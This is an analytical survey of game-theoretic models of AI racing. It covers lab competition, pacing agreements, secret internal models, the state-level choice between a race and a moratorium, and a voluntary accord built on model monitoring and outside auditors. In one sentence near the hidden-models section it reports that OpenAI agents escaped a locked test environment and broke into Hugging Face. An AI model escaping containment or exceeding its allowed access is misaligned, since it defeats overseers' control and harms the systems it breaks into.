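In UChicago Harris's more hopeful account of the other model, a firm that credibly commits to moving more slowly leads its competitors to slow as well, and all of them can end up better off. Gan finds that the response to a small act of restraint depends on the number of labs. With two labs, the rival always slows down. With three, the other two slow only if the prize is worth more than three times the business that each lab keeps anyway, and with four, the prize must be worth more than eight times that business. Otherwise the rivals speed up. A commitment is therefore most likely to spread in a concentrated industry.

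### Publishing everything

Open source, in Gan's idealised sense, means that every lab publishes its capability findings immediately. Labs then slow to the same pace as under the common rule, however many there are. The contest disappears because no lab can get ahead. The externality also disappears, because each lab's research advances one shared frontier, and the lab gains speed from it only in proportion to the hazard it adds. With separate frontiers, a lab gets the full benefit of its own speed but counts only a third of the hazard.

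Gan lists several ways real releases fall short. A lab that delays publication keeps a head start in the meantime, private research gives labs a reason to hurry again, and foreign rivals can read the findings too. The model also covers only the danger that AI pursues goals its developers did not intend, and leaves out what other people might do with published methods. The result is therefore better evidence about what drives racing than about what labs should release.

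### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page pact that Trump called "morally binding". Each company promises four layers of control: internal monitoring of its models, a team that checks whether the monitoring works, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of its board. The companies also promised to work to keep their systems from hacking into others in unintended ways, according to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026). Anthropic's Dario Amodei called the pact only "a start".

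The accord had no dates until December. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies have now agreed to form the internal team, hire the auditor and publish a timetable for technical controls by December 31. They also aim to hold a first board review by January 31, 2027, when minimum internal standards are due. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

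Gan concludes that the accord will not slow the race, because it does not limit research. Each lab's hurdle stays at 8.3 percent a month, and each lab still puts half its chips into capability research. Writing the four layers into law would make them binding, but each lab would still choose its own speed. A voluntary promise to go slower would also fail, because every lab would gain by speeding up from the common rule's pace.

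The accord could still lower risk if audits lead labs to do more or better safety work, but the labs would offset part of the benefit by going faster. If safety research became 25 percent more productive, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 percent at an unchanged pace. But racing labs would raise their research share from 50 to 61 percent, so the chance would fall only to 66 percent. This is a milder form of the risk compensation that Stafford and colleagues found, because the improvement still lowers risk.

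Gan's verdict assumes that audits change only safety work and never stop a model. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra when it fell short on safety, so a check that can block a model can also limit speed. The accord doesn't require companies to stop when an auditor objects, or to publish the auditor's findings.

A limit on speed would also raise legal questions, because competitors would be agreeing to hold back their own development. Gan cites a law firm's warning that even the accord's regular meetings to set standards may raise antitrust concerns. US guidance calls for judging some joint standard-setting case by case, by its effects on competition. Gan thinks the model supports treating rules on research pace differently from agreements on prices or output. But the model leaves out prices and customer demand, so it can't show that such rules would be harmless to customers.

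### Mergers

Mergers lower the chance of catastrophe in both models, but by very different amounts. Going from three labs to two cuts it from 75 to 53 percent in Gan's scenario, and from 25 to 22 percent in the invented fixed-pool example.

Gan's figure leaves out the third lab and its chips, but a merged lab would have both sets of chips. Under the model's square-root rule, doubling the chips would make research about 40 percent faster at the same research share, which would offset part of the gain. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues handle this better because they keep total resources the same when firms combine. They find that consolidation improves welfare in some environments but not all.

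A merger within one country also leaves foreign competitors in place. Gan's main model includes only domestic labs, so it can't show how far a national merger would slow a race against serious foreign rivals.

### The case for more competitors

A newcomer with different aims can make a race safer. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that cautious public entry can do this, and UChicago Harris describes such entry as a government-backed AI project that puts safety ahead of speed. The project offers a safer route to AGI and encourages private firms to be more careful. These benefits depend on the project staying cautious after it falls behind, which a government that fears losing the race might not allow.

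Competition can also make firms too slow. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026), a working paper from the Toulouse School of Economics, studies when firms deploy AI of uncertain safety, rather than how they divide a budget. The advantage of moving first can lead a firm to deploy too early, which is more likely when the firms' technologies are similar. But a firm can also learn from a rival's deployment without taking the risk. Firms may therefore wait for others to go first, and too few may enter. This delays a useful product when AI has ordinary, visible failures, and it would not protect firms if one deployment could destroy everyone.

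The most direct challenge comes from Polborn, who developed the fixed-pool model with two others. In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025), players choose how far to push an unsafe activity that threatens all of them if it passes an unknown threshold. The danger arises with just two competitors, and adding more makes them less reckless. In equilibrium, all players choose the same level of activity, and only the most reckless player determines which levels are possible.

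More players can mean more care, and a likely reason is that each player's expected gain from a risky step shrinks as the field grows, while its expected loss from a disaster does not. Suppose a risky step raises a player's chance of winning a prize of 100 by half and adds 5 percentage points to the chance of a disaster that would cost it 200. With two players, the chance of winning rises from 50 to 75 percent, so the player gains 25 and loses about 10 on average. With ten players, the chance rises from 10 to 15 percent, so the player gains only 5 and still loses about 10.

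In the main version of Gan's model, the industry's total hazard at a given pace stays fixed as labs join, so each lab's share shrinks. If each lab instead adds the same hazard however many rivals it has, the hurdle is 7.5 percent for two labs, 8.3 for three, 8.0 for four and 7.5 for five. The hurdle falls beyond three labs, so each lab races a little less hard. Total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated, because more labs could cause a catastrophe.

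More competitors can therefore make each firm more careful without making the world safer. Polborn's result also gives little support for partial mergers. If the danger appears with the second competitor and eases as more enter, a merger that cuts five firms to four makes the remaining firms more reckless, and the danger disappears only when a single developer is left.

These payoffs leave out other problems with having a single developer. Gan's common rule omits customers' gains from better AI, which would favour a faster pace, and outsiders' losses from a catastrophe, which would favour a slower one. The models also omit what a firm with no rivals might do with the most powerful AI in the world.

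## When rivals can stop or slow together

At the World Economic Forum's meeting in Davos in January 2026, someone asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause in AI development if every company and country joined in. "I think so," he said, according to Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help*. In another session, Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would like progress to be as slow as Hassabis expected, but that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement" to slow down. The World Economic Forum's transcript shows that he was referring to geopolitical rivals, and that he was confident he and Hassabis could work out the competition between their companies.

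In July, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing AI development (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). Their statement did not ask any company to slow down yet (Fortune, 2026). In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) went further and called for slower development, though not for a halt to training.

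Most of the models covered so far can't represent a promise to hold back as long as a rival does. Fudenberg and Koh's two models can, because each firm watches the other and responds. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) starts from the Davos remarks and examines why firms find it hard to stop together. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* starts from Amodei's essay and examines when firms that care only about profit would slow to a safe pace without government intervention.

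### Stopping for good

In *Racing to Ruin*, two identical firms improve their technology at the same fixed speed, and each decides only when to stop. Stopping is permanent, and each firm sees immediately when the other stops. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. While the more advanced firm is still developing, a disaster can happen at any moment and would end both firms' profits forever. If both firms stop before a disaster, the risk ends and both keep earning from the technology they have built.

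A firm that carries on for another moment raises all its later profits by a small percentage and runs a small risk of losing them all. Carrying on pays as long as its profit grows faster than the hazard. That growth depends partly on the rival. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, better technology makes a firm's market more valuable, at a rate of 0.3 per unit of time, and also draws customers away from the rival. For two firms that are level, the second effect adds another 0.5, provided the rival stands still. The hazard starts at 0.2 and grows exponentially at a rate of 0.4. The model's formulas then give these stopping points:

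| Who chooses the stopping point | Stops at | Disaster risk |
|---|---|---|
| Both firms jointly | 1.01 | 22% |
| A monopolist, whose rival never got started | 1.91 | 44% |
| A firm level with a rival that it takes to be frozen | 3.47 | 78% |

Fudenberg and Koh prove that in every equilibrium the more advanced firm stops between the monopolist's point and the frozen-rival point. A firm that assumes its rival is frozen is too optimistic, because it expects every step forward to win customers when a rival that is still racing will take them back. At 3.47 the hazard is so high that even this firm would stop.

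That is why the race can't go further. If one firm stops at 3.47, its rival can gain customers by continuing, but the gain no longer outweighs the danger, so the rival stops too. The first firm knows this, so it loses nothing by stopping first. If it continued, it would do worse than the optimist expects, because its rival might continue as well. The same reasoning applies to more than two firms, as long as each sees the others stop.

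The race also can't end before the point where a monopolist would stop. Fudenberg and Koh assume that facing a more advanced rival never reduces a firm's percentage gain from its own progress. The last firm still developing therefore has at least as much reason to continue as a monopolist would. The two firms can't stop together before that point either, because each would gain by continuing a little longer than the other.

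In this example, one equilibrium has both firms racing to 3.47, where the disaster risk is 78 percent. The firm expected to stop first picks the date that suits it best. If it stopped earlier, its rival would keep going and take its customers, so it waits until the rival would stop immediately too. Perfect observation guarantees that the race ends, but both firms would have preferred to stop much earlier, at 1.01. When market shares are almost twice as sensitive to technology, the firms stop at different dates, both before the ceiling.

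### When news travels slowly

A lab can stop training without anyone outside noticing, so Fudenberg and Koh add a random delay before a firm learns that its rival has stopped. Their example uses constant rates, which are easiest to read as yearly. Firms discount the future at 10 percent a year. A firm's profit rises at 50 percent a year from its own development and falls at 25 percent a year from its rival's. While anyone is developing, disaster arrives at a rate of 1 a year, or after one year on average.

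The danger outweighs the 50 percent gain, so each firm would stop today if it knew the other would. Stopping together is worth 10 times a firm's current yearly profit, while racing until disaster is worth 1.18 times that profit. Stopping alone, if the rival never notices, is worth only 0.74 times that profit, because the firm still faces the danger and loses its market to the rival.

If the news takes long enough to arrive, racing until disaster becomes an equilibrium. In the example, the average delay has to exceed 15 years, which is very long when disaster is likely within one year. A firm will stop even if its rival probably won't notice in time, because surviving is worth more than eight times as much as racing. A shorter delay is enough when the case for stopping is weaker. If the hazard were 0.55 instead of 1 and the rival's progress cost a firm only 5 percent a year, the threshold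 would fall to two years.

Faster news that a rival has stopped rules out endless racing, but it also tempts each firm to stop second. With a delay of one month, stopping first is worth about 9.1 times current profit. A firm that keeps racing after its rival has stopped, and stops when the news arrives, gets 9.6. Each firm would therefore rather wait for the other, which makes this a war of attrition. It can't last long, because every extra day risks the whole 10 to gain about 0.5. Fudenberg and Koh show that once news is fast enough, the average overshoot beyond the ceiling shrinks in proportion to the delay.

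### A rival that might never stop

The argument so far assumes that each firm is sure its rival is rational. Fudenberg and Koh then allow for a "crazy" type of rival that never stops, whatever it sees. Each firm knows its own type but only the probability that its rival is rational. This probability represents trust in the model.

If news takes two years on average and the other numbers stay the same, trust falls into three zones:

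| Chance that the rival is rational | Equilibria |
|---|---|
| Below 9% | Nobody ever stops, and disaster is certain |
| 9% to 17% | Rational firms may stop at once, or never |
| Above 17% | Two rational firms are unlikely to race forever |

The upper border is the lowest probability of a rational rival at which a firm would stop first. Stopping first is worth 3.24 if the rival is rational, because the rival follows once the news arrives, and 0.74 if the rival is crazy. At a 17 percent chance of a rational rival, the expected value of stopping first equals the 1.18 from racing.

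Rational firms need less trust in each other when they plan to stop on the same day. A firm that kept racing to check on its rival would lose 4.55 if the rival had stopped, because both would face the danger until it found out. It would gain only 0.44 if the rival was crazy. Stopping as planned is better even if the odds that the rival is rational are only about one to ten.

In the high zone, the chance that two rational firms both race forever is at most the square of the ratio between the odds of rationality at the zone's border and the actual odds. When each firm thinks the other equally likely to be rational or crazy, the bound is about 4 percent. But trust makes a stop possible only between firms that are willing to stop. If half of all firms really are crazy, three pairs in four contain at least one crazy firm, whose race leads to disaster whatever the other firm does.

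These thresholds are low because the model assumes a technology that usually destroys its makers within a year. If the technology were less dangerous, a firm would need more trust in its rival before stopping first. With a hazard of 0.6 instead of 1, for example, it would need to believe there was about a 38 percent chance that its rival was rational.

When trust is low, learning sooner that a rival has stopped can make it harder for firms to stop. Suppose each firm gives its rival an 8 percent chance of being rational. If news of a stop takes more than about 2.3 years to arrive, the two can still stop together on an agreed day. With a shorter delay, each firm loses little by waiting to see the other stop, so it prefers to keep racing until then, and the agreement fails. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only when the delay drops below about seven months. Transparency therefore helps a firm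 that is willing to stop first but hurts firms that plan to stop together, and a partial improvement can leave them unable to do either.

American policy offers an example close to the lowest zone. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quoted the US Treasury's objection to slowing down: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause". A government certain of this does best to race, even if it is wrong. If China's government were equally certain about the United States, both would race to disaster even if each would gladly have stopped. The model can't show whether the belief is true.

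### Pauses that end and dangers that remain

Two assumptions in *Racing to Ruin* fit AI badly, and Fudenberg and Koh discuss both. One is that a firm that stops can never restart. OpenAI paused training twice in 2026 and meant to resume both times. If firms can restart, the paper's proof that the race ends by the ceiling no longer holds. Threats to resume could keep a race going past the ceiling, or could make both firms stop earlier, at a safer point.

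The other is that stopping removes the danger. If the most advanced system remains dangerous after development ends, a firm that stops still bears the existing risk and avoids only the increase that further development would bring. Suppose a firm discounts the future at 5 percent a year, and the next step would raise its profit by 10 percent and add one percentage point to a permanent yearly risk of disaster. If there is no risk yet, the added risk lowers the value of the business by 17 percent, so the firm stops. If the risk is already 20 percent a year, the same increase lowers the value by only 4 percent, so the firm goes on. In this version, if further development adds no risk, even a very high existing risk gives firms no reason to stop.

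### Capability against a safety threshold

Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* changes both assumptions. Firms can speed up, slow down or pause at any moment, and a dangerous system stays dangerous until safety catches up with it. The model resembles Carlsmith's picture of a capability frontier and a safety range, with competition added.

Each firm chooses a speed between 0 and 1. A safety threshold, the most advanced capability that current safety methods can handle, rises at a fixed speed g, which is slower than a firm at full speed. There is no danger while the more advanced firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, the hazard never falls as the gap widens. These are the symbols, with the values in the paper's main example:

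| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| g | Speed of safety progress, when a racing firm's speed is 1 | 0.5 |
| α | Growth in a firm's profit per unit of its own capability | 2 |
| β | Fall in its profit per unit of its rival's capability | 1 |
| r | Discount rate | 3 |
| Effective hazard | The constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold exactly as bad as the real, rising hazard does | 0.9 |

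Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more when both advance. Development costs nothing, so slowing down saves a firm no money.

The model has two simple equilibria. In the racing equilibrium, both firms go at full speed whatever happens. In the pacing equilibrium, firms that are level race up to the safety threshold and then keep to the threshold's speed. If one firm is ahead, the other races until it catches up, and the leader chooses when to wait for it.

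Which of these patterns is an equilibrium depends on how the effective hazard compares with two cutoffs:

(1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α

The lower cutoff, (1 − g)(α − β), is the extra profit growth each firm gets when both race instead of pacing. Racing adds 1 − g units of capability per unit of time, and each unit that both firms gain is worth α − β to each of them. If the hazard is below this cutoff, both firms would rather race together than pace together, and no agreement to pace lasts. A firm can secure at least the payoff of a joint race by racing forever, whatever its rival does, so the rival can't persuade it to pace.

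The upper cutoff concerns a leader whose rival will race regardless. Only the leader can lower the danger alone, because the hazard depends on the more advanced firm. If it slows to the safe speed, it gives up 1 − g units of capability per unit of time, each worth α to it. When the hazard is above (1 − g)α, the added safety is worth more to the leader than the lost capability, so it slows down even though its rival races, and racing is no longer an equilibrium.

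In the example, firms race below 0.5, and racing is not an equilibrium above 1.0. Between these cutoffs, either pattern can persist.

### Slowing alone and slowing together

At 0.9, the example lies in the middle region. Suppose one firm starts on the safety threshold with a lead of 0.10. If both firms race, the leader's payoff is 0.3448 per unit of its initial profit.

If the leader instead slows to g = 0.5, the rival catches up in 0.2 units of time. The leader's profit stays level during that time, because its own progress exactly offsets the effect of its rival's, and the period is worth 0.150 to the leader. Discounting reduces the value of everything afterward to 55 percent. If the rival keeps racing and the leader rejoins the race, the future is worth 0.3448 before discounting, for a total of 0.3396. That is less than the leader would get from racing immediately, so it doesn't slow down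 alone. If the rival slows once it has caught up, the future is worth 0.400 before discounting, and the total is about 0.370.

The leader's choice therefore depends on what it expects its rival to do after catching up. This is the stag hunt again, although Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) and Transformer both call the labs' position a prisoner's dilemma. Firms that see and respond to each other's speed do not face a prisoner's dilemma in the middle region, because neither gains by breaking a pact if the other will then break it too. Fudenberg and Koh also allow strategies that depend on the whole past, such as pacing until any firm races and then racing forever. These threats do not widen the region where permanent pacing is possible, which is still the region above the lower cutoff.

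*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposed legislation that would include speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. In the middle region, such a law would mainly have to convince each firm that the others will pace. Below the lower cutoff, it would have to hold back firms that would all rather race.

### What the leader gives up

In the pacing equilibrium, the leader loses its lead. The laggard never slows down, because it isn't creating the danger and because slowing would make the leader less willing to wait for it. The leader accepts this only if its lead is small. In the example, the leader does better to slow immediately if its lead is under about 0.29, meaning it earns less than about 2.4 times as much as its rival. A leader further ahead does better to keep racing, at least for a while.

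This fits poorly with Amodei's case for coordination. He argues that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". Firms could try to achieve this by all slowing at once and keeping their relative positions, but the laggard would have to agree to stay behind, which it doesn't do in this equilibrium.

Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX were among the rivals who backed Amodei's proposal, according to Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). Karpf notes that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive called for pacing, and asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. In the model, a leader that really waits for its rivals gives up some of its advantage, so a call to wait can't simply be a way to protect a lead. But a rule that fixed everyone's speed from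 today would protect that lead.

Cooperation between the firms can also be more dangerous than pacing. When profits grow fast enough relative to the discount rate and the hazard, Fudenberg and Koh find an equilibrium in which the firms take turns at risky development and both earn more than under pacing. Such a pact would expose everyone else to the added danger.

### Faster safety research

Raising g favours pacing, since both cutoffs shrink with 1 − g. If safety moves at 90 percent of full speed instead of 50 percent, the cutoffs fall from 0.5 and 1.0 to 0.1 and 0.2. But racing also becomes less dangerous, because capabilities pull away from safety more slowly. In the example, the effective hazard falls from 0.9 to about 0.26, which is above the new upper cutoff of 0.2, so racing is no longer an equilibrium. Fudenberg and Koh prove that when the hazard never accelerates with distance from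 the threshold, the fall in the cutoffs always matters at least as much as the fall in danger.

This differs from the risk compensation in Stafford and colleagues' model, where a state is tempted to use technology it was holding back once that technology becomes safer. In this model, safety research moves the threshold, so firms that pace themselves also advance faster and have less to gain by breaking away.

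But faster safety progress can't always end the race. The example assumes that the hazard rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold, with a slope of 6.4. At g = 0.5, racing is an equilibrium for any slope up to about 7.5. That maximum falls to just under 4.8 at g = 0.9 and approaches 4 as g approaches 1. For a technology with a slope of 3, racing therefore remains an equilibrium however fast safety progresses, because the danger of outrunning safety shrinks to zero along with the advantage. This result depends on the hazard starting at zero at the threshold. If crossing the threshold by any margin brought a fixed hazard, a high enough g would always make racing unattractive.

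Greater patience has an effect in the same direction as faster safety progress. When the hazard rises over time, the worst danger comes late in the race, and a firm that discounts the future heavily gives that danger almost no weight.

Pacing is also harder to start late. If capabilities are already far ahead of safety, even firms that are tied keep racing, because a pause would leave them exposed for a long time with no growth. Holding to the threshold from the beginning avoids this problem.

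### Hidden models

AI companies use their best models internally before they release them. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a fixed lag between building a model and deploying it. Until deployment, the model earns nothing, poses no danger and stays invisible to the rival. A firm that has promised to pace can therefore race in secret for the length of the lag. By the time its rival sees the first forbidden model and responds, the cheating firm has built a lead that it keeps.

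The longest lag at which pacing survives follows from comparing the cheat's payoff with the payoff from pacing. With the example's values, but with a constant hazard above the threshold, the formula gives:

| Hazard above the threshold | Longest lag that allows pacing |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1.0 or more | Any |

In one unit of time, a racing firm would multiply its profit by about seven if its rival stood still. At a hazard of 0.6, a lag long enough for profit to grow by a fifth is too long to sustain joint pacing. When the lag exceeds the limit, both firms would still prefer joint pacing to joint racing, but each would gain by cheating, so the stag hunt becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Joint racing is an equilibrium at any lag.

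Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can gain by committing to reveal internal progress, and suggest placing outside evaluators inside the companies. Amodei proposes the same first step, with evaluators given access like an employee's, and calls it the key to verifying any commitment on pace. Anthropic committed to this on its own in September, and Amodei wrote in November that the work had begun.

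In the model, evaluators shorten the lag only if rivals hear what they find. If an evaluator reports only to the company's board or a regulator, the rival knows no more than before. Both sides also need to be open. If Anthropic's rivals can see everything it builds, Anthropic has no reason to cheat, but a rival that hides its own models still does.

This result supports transparency more than *Racing to Ruin* does, where faster news could break an agreement. In that model, a firm doubted whether its rival would ever stop, and better news meant it had less to lose by waiting to find out. In the hidden-model version, both firms are known to be rational and start out pacing, so seeing more can only deter cheating. Evaluators inside the labs therefore work better for rivals who trust each other's motives than for rivals who don't.

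The assumption that a hidden model causes no danger no longer holds. Axios reported that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had escaped from a locked test environment. If internal models are dangerous too, a firm racing in secret bears the risk before it earns anything, which makes cheating less attractive. Outsiders also would not know when the danger had begun.

### Who has to believe in the danger

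Both models assume that the firms know the hazard. In the pacing example, firms only race when the hazard is below one threshold, and racing ends above a second threshold twice as high. Estimates of the danger from AI, such as those in Gan's main scenario and the surveys of researchers, differ by far more than a factor of two, so the model can't show which region the real labs are in.

Disagreement between the firms can also prevent permanent pacing, which requires each firm to expect to do better if both pace than if both race. Suppose one firm puts the effective hazard at 0.9 and the other at 0.4. The second races because it prefers a joint race to joint pacing. The first would pace if the second did, but its estimate is below the upper cutoff of 1.0, so it races too. One sceptical firm is therefore enough to prevent joint pacing, and evidence of danger that persuades it does more to bring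 pacing about than evidence that further alarms the worried firm.

The two firms also differ only in their starting point, with the same profit formula, discount rate and threshold. Real labs may differ in how much their income depends on having the best model, and the lab that depends on it most has the highest cutoffs and is the hardest to bring into a pact. A third developer outside the pact would matter once it passed the others, because the danger depends on the most advanced developer. Axios reports that American labs and policymakers fear that China will do this, as its freely downloadable models are closing the gap.

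The model also leaves out the money at stake, so racing costs nothing and pausing saves nothing. In practice a pause would save computing costs, which favours restraint, but a company that has committed to pay for data centres must keep paying whether or not it uses them. Axios puts the share of the stock market tied to AI at roughly 40 percent. Investors who expect fast growth could punish a company for pacing even when its rivals pace too.

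The assumption that safety progresses at a fixed speed probably affects the results most. The threshold rises at speed g whether the firms race or pause, and whether or not they spend anything on safety. In reality, safety progress comes largely from the labs. If each lab's safety work also raised its rivals' threshold, each would do too little of it, as in Emery-Xu and colleagues' public-good problem. If pacing freed people and chips for safety work, g would rise once the firms slowed, and pacing would be easier to sustain than the cutoffs imply.

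Safety progress may also depend on how advanced the models are. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. He compares it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks today's models are rich enough to learn from, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, g was close to zero while capabilities were low, and it would fall again once researchers had learned what they could from the current models. A long pause would then be worth less than the game-theoretic model implies, and a slow advance that kept supplying new systems to study would be worth more.

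## States choosing between a race and a moratorium

The US Treasury objects to slowing down on the grounds that America can't pause because China won't. Models of two rival governments differ on whether this is a good reason to race. It is a good reason in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* however bad the disaster would be, but not in Roussel and colleagues' model once the disaster is bad enough. The two models make different assumptions about what a state achieves by holding back.

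### Why the size of the disaster drops out

In the preemption model, either state can deploy AGI, and the first deployment ends the game. V is the value of the prize, I is the cost of deploying, p is the chance that the AI is safe, and D is what each state loses if it isn't. If the winner takes the whole prize, the expected payoffs are:

deploy first: pV − (1 − p)D − I

wait while the rival deploys: −(1 − p)D

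The expected loss from disaster, (1 − p)D, appears in both lines and cancels. A state therefore deploys first whenever

V > I/p

Giving the loser a share of the prize changes the right-hand side but doesn't bring D back.

Suppose I = 10, p = 0.8 and V = 20. If each state would lose 100 in a disaster, the payoff is −14 for deploying first and −20 for waiting. If each would lose 1,000, the payoffs are −194 and −200. Deploying first is better by 6 in both cases.

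A state that deploys here expects to end up worse off than if nobody deployed. To break even, it would need a prize of at least (I + (1 − p)D)/p, which is 37.5 when D is 100. The paper calls the range between the two thresholds, 12.5 to 37.5 in this example, the "suicide region". When D is 1,000, the region runs from 12.5 to 262.5, because a worse disaster raises only the upper threshold. States therefore deploy at an expected loss for a wider range of prizes. The paper places the current race between the United States and China inside this region, but this is an assumption, because it doesn't estimate V, D or p.

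### When the size matters again

D cancels only if the rival is certain to deploy, at the same moment and with the same chance of disaster. If any of these conditions fails even slightly, D no longer cancels.

In the paper's formula for safety, p rises with the time spent on research. Suppose that if one state waits, its rival deploys a little later, when p has risen from 0.8 to 0.82. Waiting then lowers the risk of disaster by two percentage points, and the advantage of deploying first falls from 6 to 6 − 0.02D, so a state would wait if D were above 300. The result is the same if p stays at 0.8 but there is a 10 percent chance that the rival never deploys.

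The difference can also go the other way. If a state thinks its own AI would be safe with probability 0.8 and its rival's with probability 0.75, deploying first is better by 6 + 0.05D, so the worse it expects a disaster to be, the more reason it has to hurry. The paper calls the 0.05D term the "saviour premium" and finds this reasoning in public statements by Dario Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman. Two rivals can each believe that their own AI is safer, although at least one of them must be wrong.

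The size of a shared disaster affects a state's choice only in proportion to how much deploying changes the risk of that disaster. The probability of disaster matters even if deploying doesn't change it, because an unsafe AI wins no prize. This weakens the paper's prediction that a "warning shot", meaning a limited disaster, would not slow the race. If a warning shot only made states expect a worse catastrophe, their choice would not change. But if it lowered their estimate of p, the probability that the AI is safe, from 0.8 to 0.5, the smallest prize worth deploying for would rise from 12.5 to 20.

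### If both states hold back

Comparing deploying first with waiting for the rival to deploy leaves out the case where neither state deploys. Suppose that neither deploying is worth 0 to each state, and that if both rush, each has an even chance of being first. With V = 20 and D = 100, a state gets −14 from deploying alone, −20 from being left behind and −17 when both rush. Each state therefore does best by matching its rival, whether that means holding back or rushing, which makes the suicide region a stag hunt.

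| | D = 100 | D = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither state wants to deploy | V below 12.5 | V below 12.5 |
| Stag hunt | 12.5 to 37.5 | 12.5 to 262.5 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 37.5 to 62.5 | 262.5 to 512.5 |
| Both gain from a race | V above 62.5 | V above 512.5 |

A worse disaster widens the range in which an agreement could hold. It also means a state can be less confident that its rival will hold back and still have reason to do so itself. At V = 20, a state should hold back if it thinks there is at least an 18 percent chance that its rival will too. When D is 1,000, a 1.5 percent chance is enough.

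The paper answers that it describes the end of a race already under way, in which a state should assume its rival will accelerate. That assumption may be true, but it is a claim about the rival's behavior and doesn't follow from the size of the disaster.

### Making the deployer pay

If only the deploying state bears a penalty for an unsafe AI, the penalty doesn't cancel. With a penalty of K, a state deploys first when V exceeds (I + (1 − p)K)/p. The paper sets K at 2D, which raises this threshold to the prize at which the two states together break even. In the example with D = 100, that prize is 62.5.

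A penalty of D is enough to eliminate the suicide region as the paper defines it, because it already stops a state from deploying at an expected loss to itself. The paper presents 2D as the amount needed, but the second D makes the state count its rival's loss as well.

Because nobody could collect a penalty after the end of the world, the paper proposes that developers post the money in advance, in escrow or through a catastrophe bond. A developer would forfeit it for deploying without an independent safety certificate, whether or not a disaster followed. The formula doesn't quite match this scheme, because it applies the penalty only when the AI is unsafe. If forfeiture were certain, the penalty could be smaller, at 40 instead of 200 in the example.

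Even so, the paper concedes that no government could post a sum close to the cost of global ruin. It considers the rule most useful for disasters that people survive, and notes that a smaller deposit would still delay deployment. A state's deposit would also have to be held by someone outside its government who is able to keep it, and a state that thinks it would lose its independence by coming second might give up the deposit anyway.

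### A careful state that can still win

In Roussel and colleagues' game, a state either races at s = 0.85 or pauses at s = 1. The logistic contest function decides the winner, so if both states choose the same, the one that leads by Δ in capability wins with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−Δ/σ))

where σ is the inverse of decisiveness. A state that races against a pausing rival gets a boost of (1 − s)/σ, added to Δ/σ. The payoffs are those of the 2016 model, with W for enmity, except that a disaster is worth −C to both states instead of 0, and so can be worse than a hated rival's victory.

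For equal rivals with σ = 0.1, the boost is 0.15/0.1 = 1.5, so a lone racer wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−1.5)), or 82 percent. If W = 1, a state's expected payoffs are:

| | C = 1 | C = 3 | C = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Race while the rival pauses | 0.57 | 0.33 | −0.53 |
| Both race | 0.28 | −0.03 | −1.08 |
| Pause while the rival races | 0.06 | −0.19 | −1.04 |

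The game is a prisoner's dilemma at C = 1 and a stag hunt at C = 3. At C = 10, a state does best to pause even if its rival races. According to the formulas, the game changes type at C values of about 1.6 and 8.9.

The higher border exists because a state that pauses against a racer still wins 18 percent of the time, and its win is safe. Pausing therefore lowers the risk of disaster from 15 to 12.3 percent. The state gives up most of its chance of victory for this small reduction, so C has to be very large for pausing to be worthwhile.

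In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, a high enough hazard ends racing for a similar reason. A leader can remove the added danger for a time by slowing down alone, whereas a state that waits in the preemption model does not prevent any of the danger.

Unequal rivals can make different choices. If one state leads by 0.2 and C = 2, with the other numbers unchanged, the leader pauses because it still wins 62 percent of the time. The laggard races because doing so raises its chance of winning from 12 to 38 percent. The risk of disaster is then about 6 percent, compared with 15 percent if both raced. Roussel and colleagues call this outcome "Subversion". The laggard joins the pause only when C exceeds about 3.6. Above that point, the two states need no prior trust because the leader would pause even if the laggard raced, whereas equal rivals need trust until C reaches 8.9.

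Their figure of 15 percent rests on surveys in which between 38 and 51 percent of AI researchers put the chance of such outcomes at 10 percent or more. The figure also sets how fast a racer goes, because a state that gives up more safety gains a larger boost. Changing it moves the two borders in opposite directions:

| Risk a racer accepts | Lone racer wins | Mutual pause holds if C is above | Pausing beats racing against a racer if C is above |
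|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 62% | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| 15% | 82% | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 30% | 95% | 0.6 | 21 |

States can more easily agree to end a race when it is more dangerous, because a state that kept racing alone would have more to fear. But it is harder for one state to quit without an agreement, because its rival races so fast that a careful state rarely beats it.

### A pause that still produces a winner

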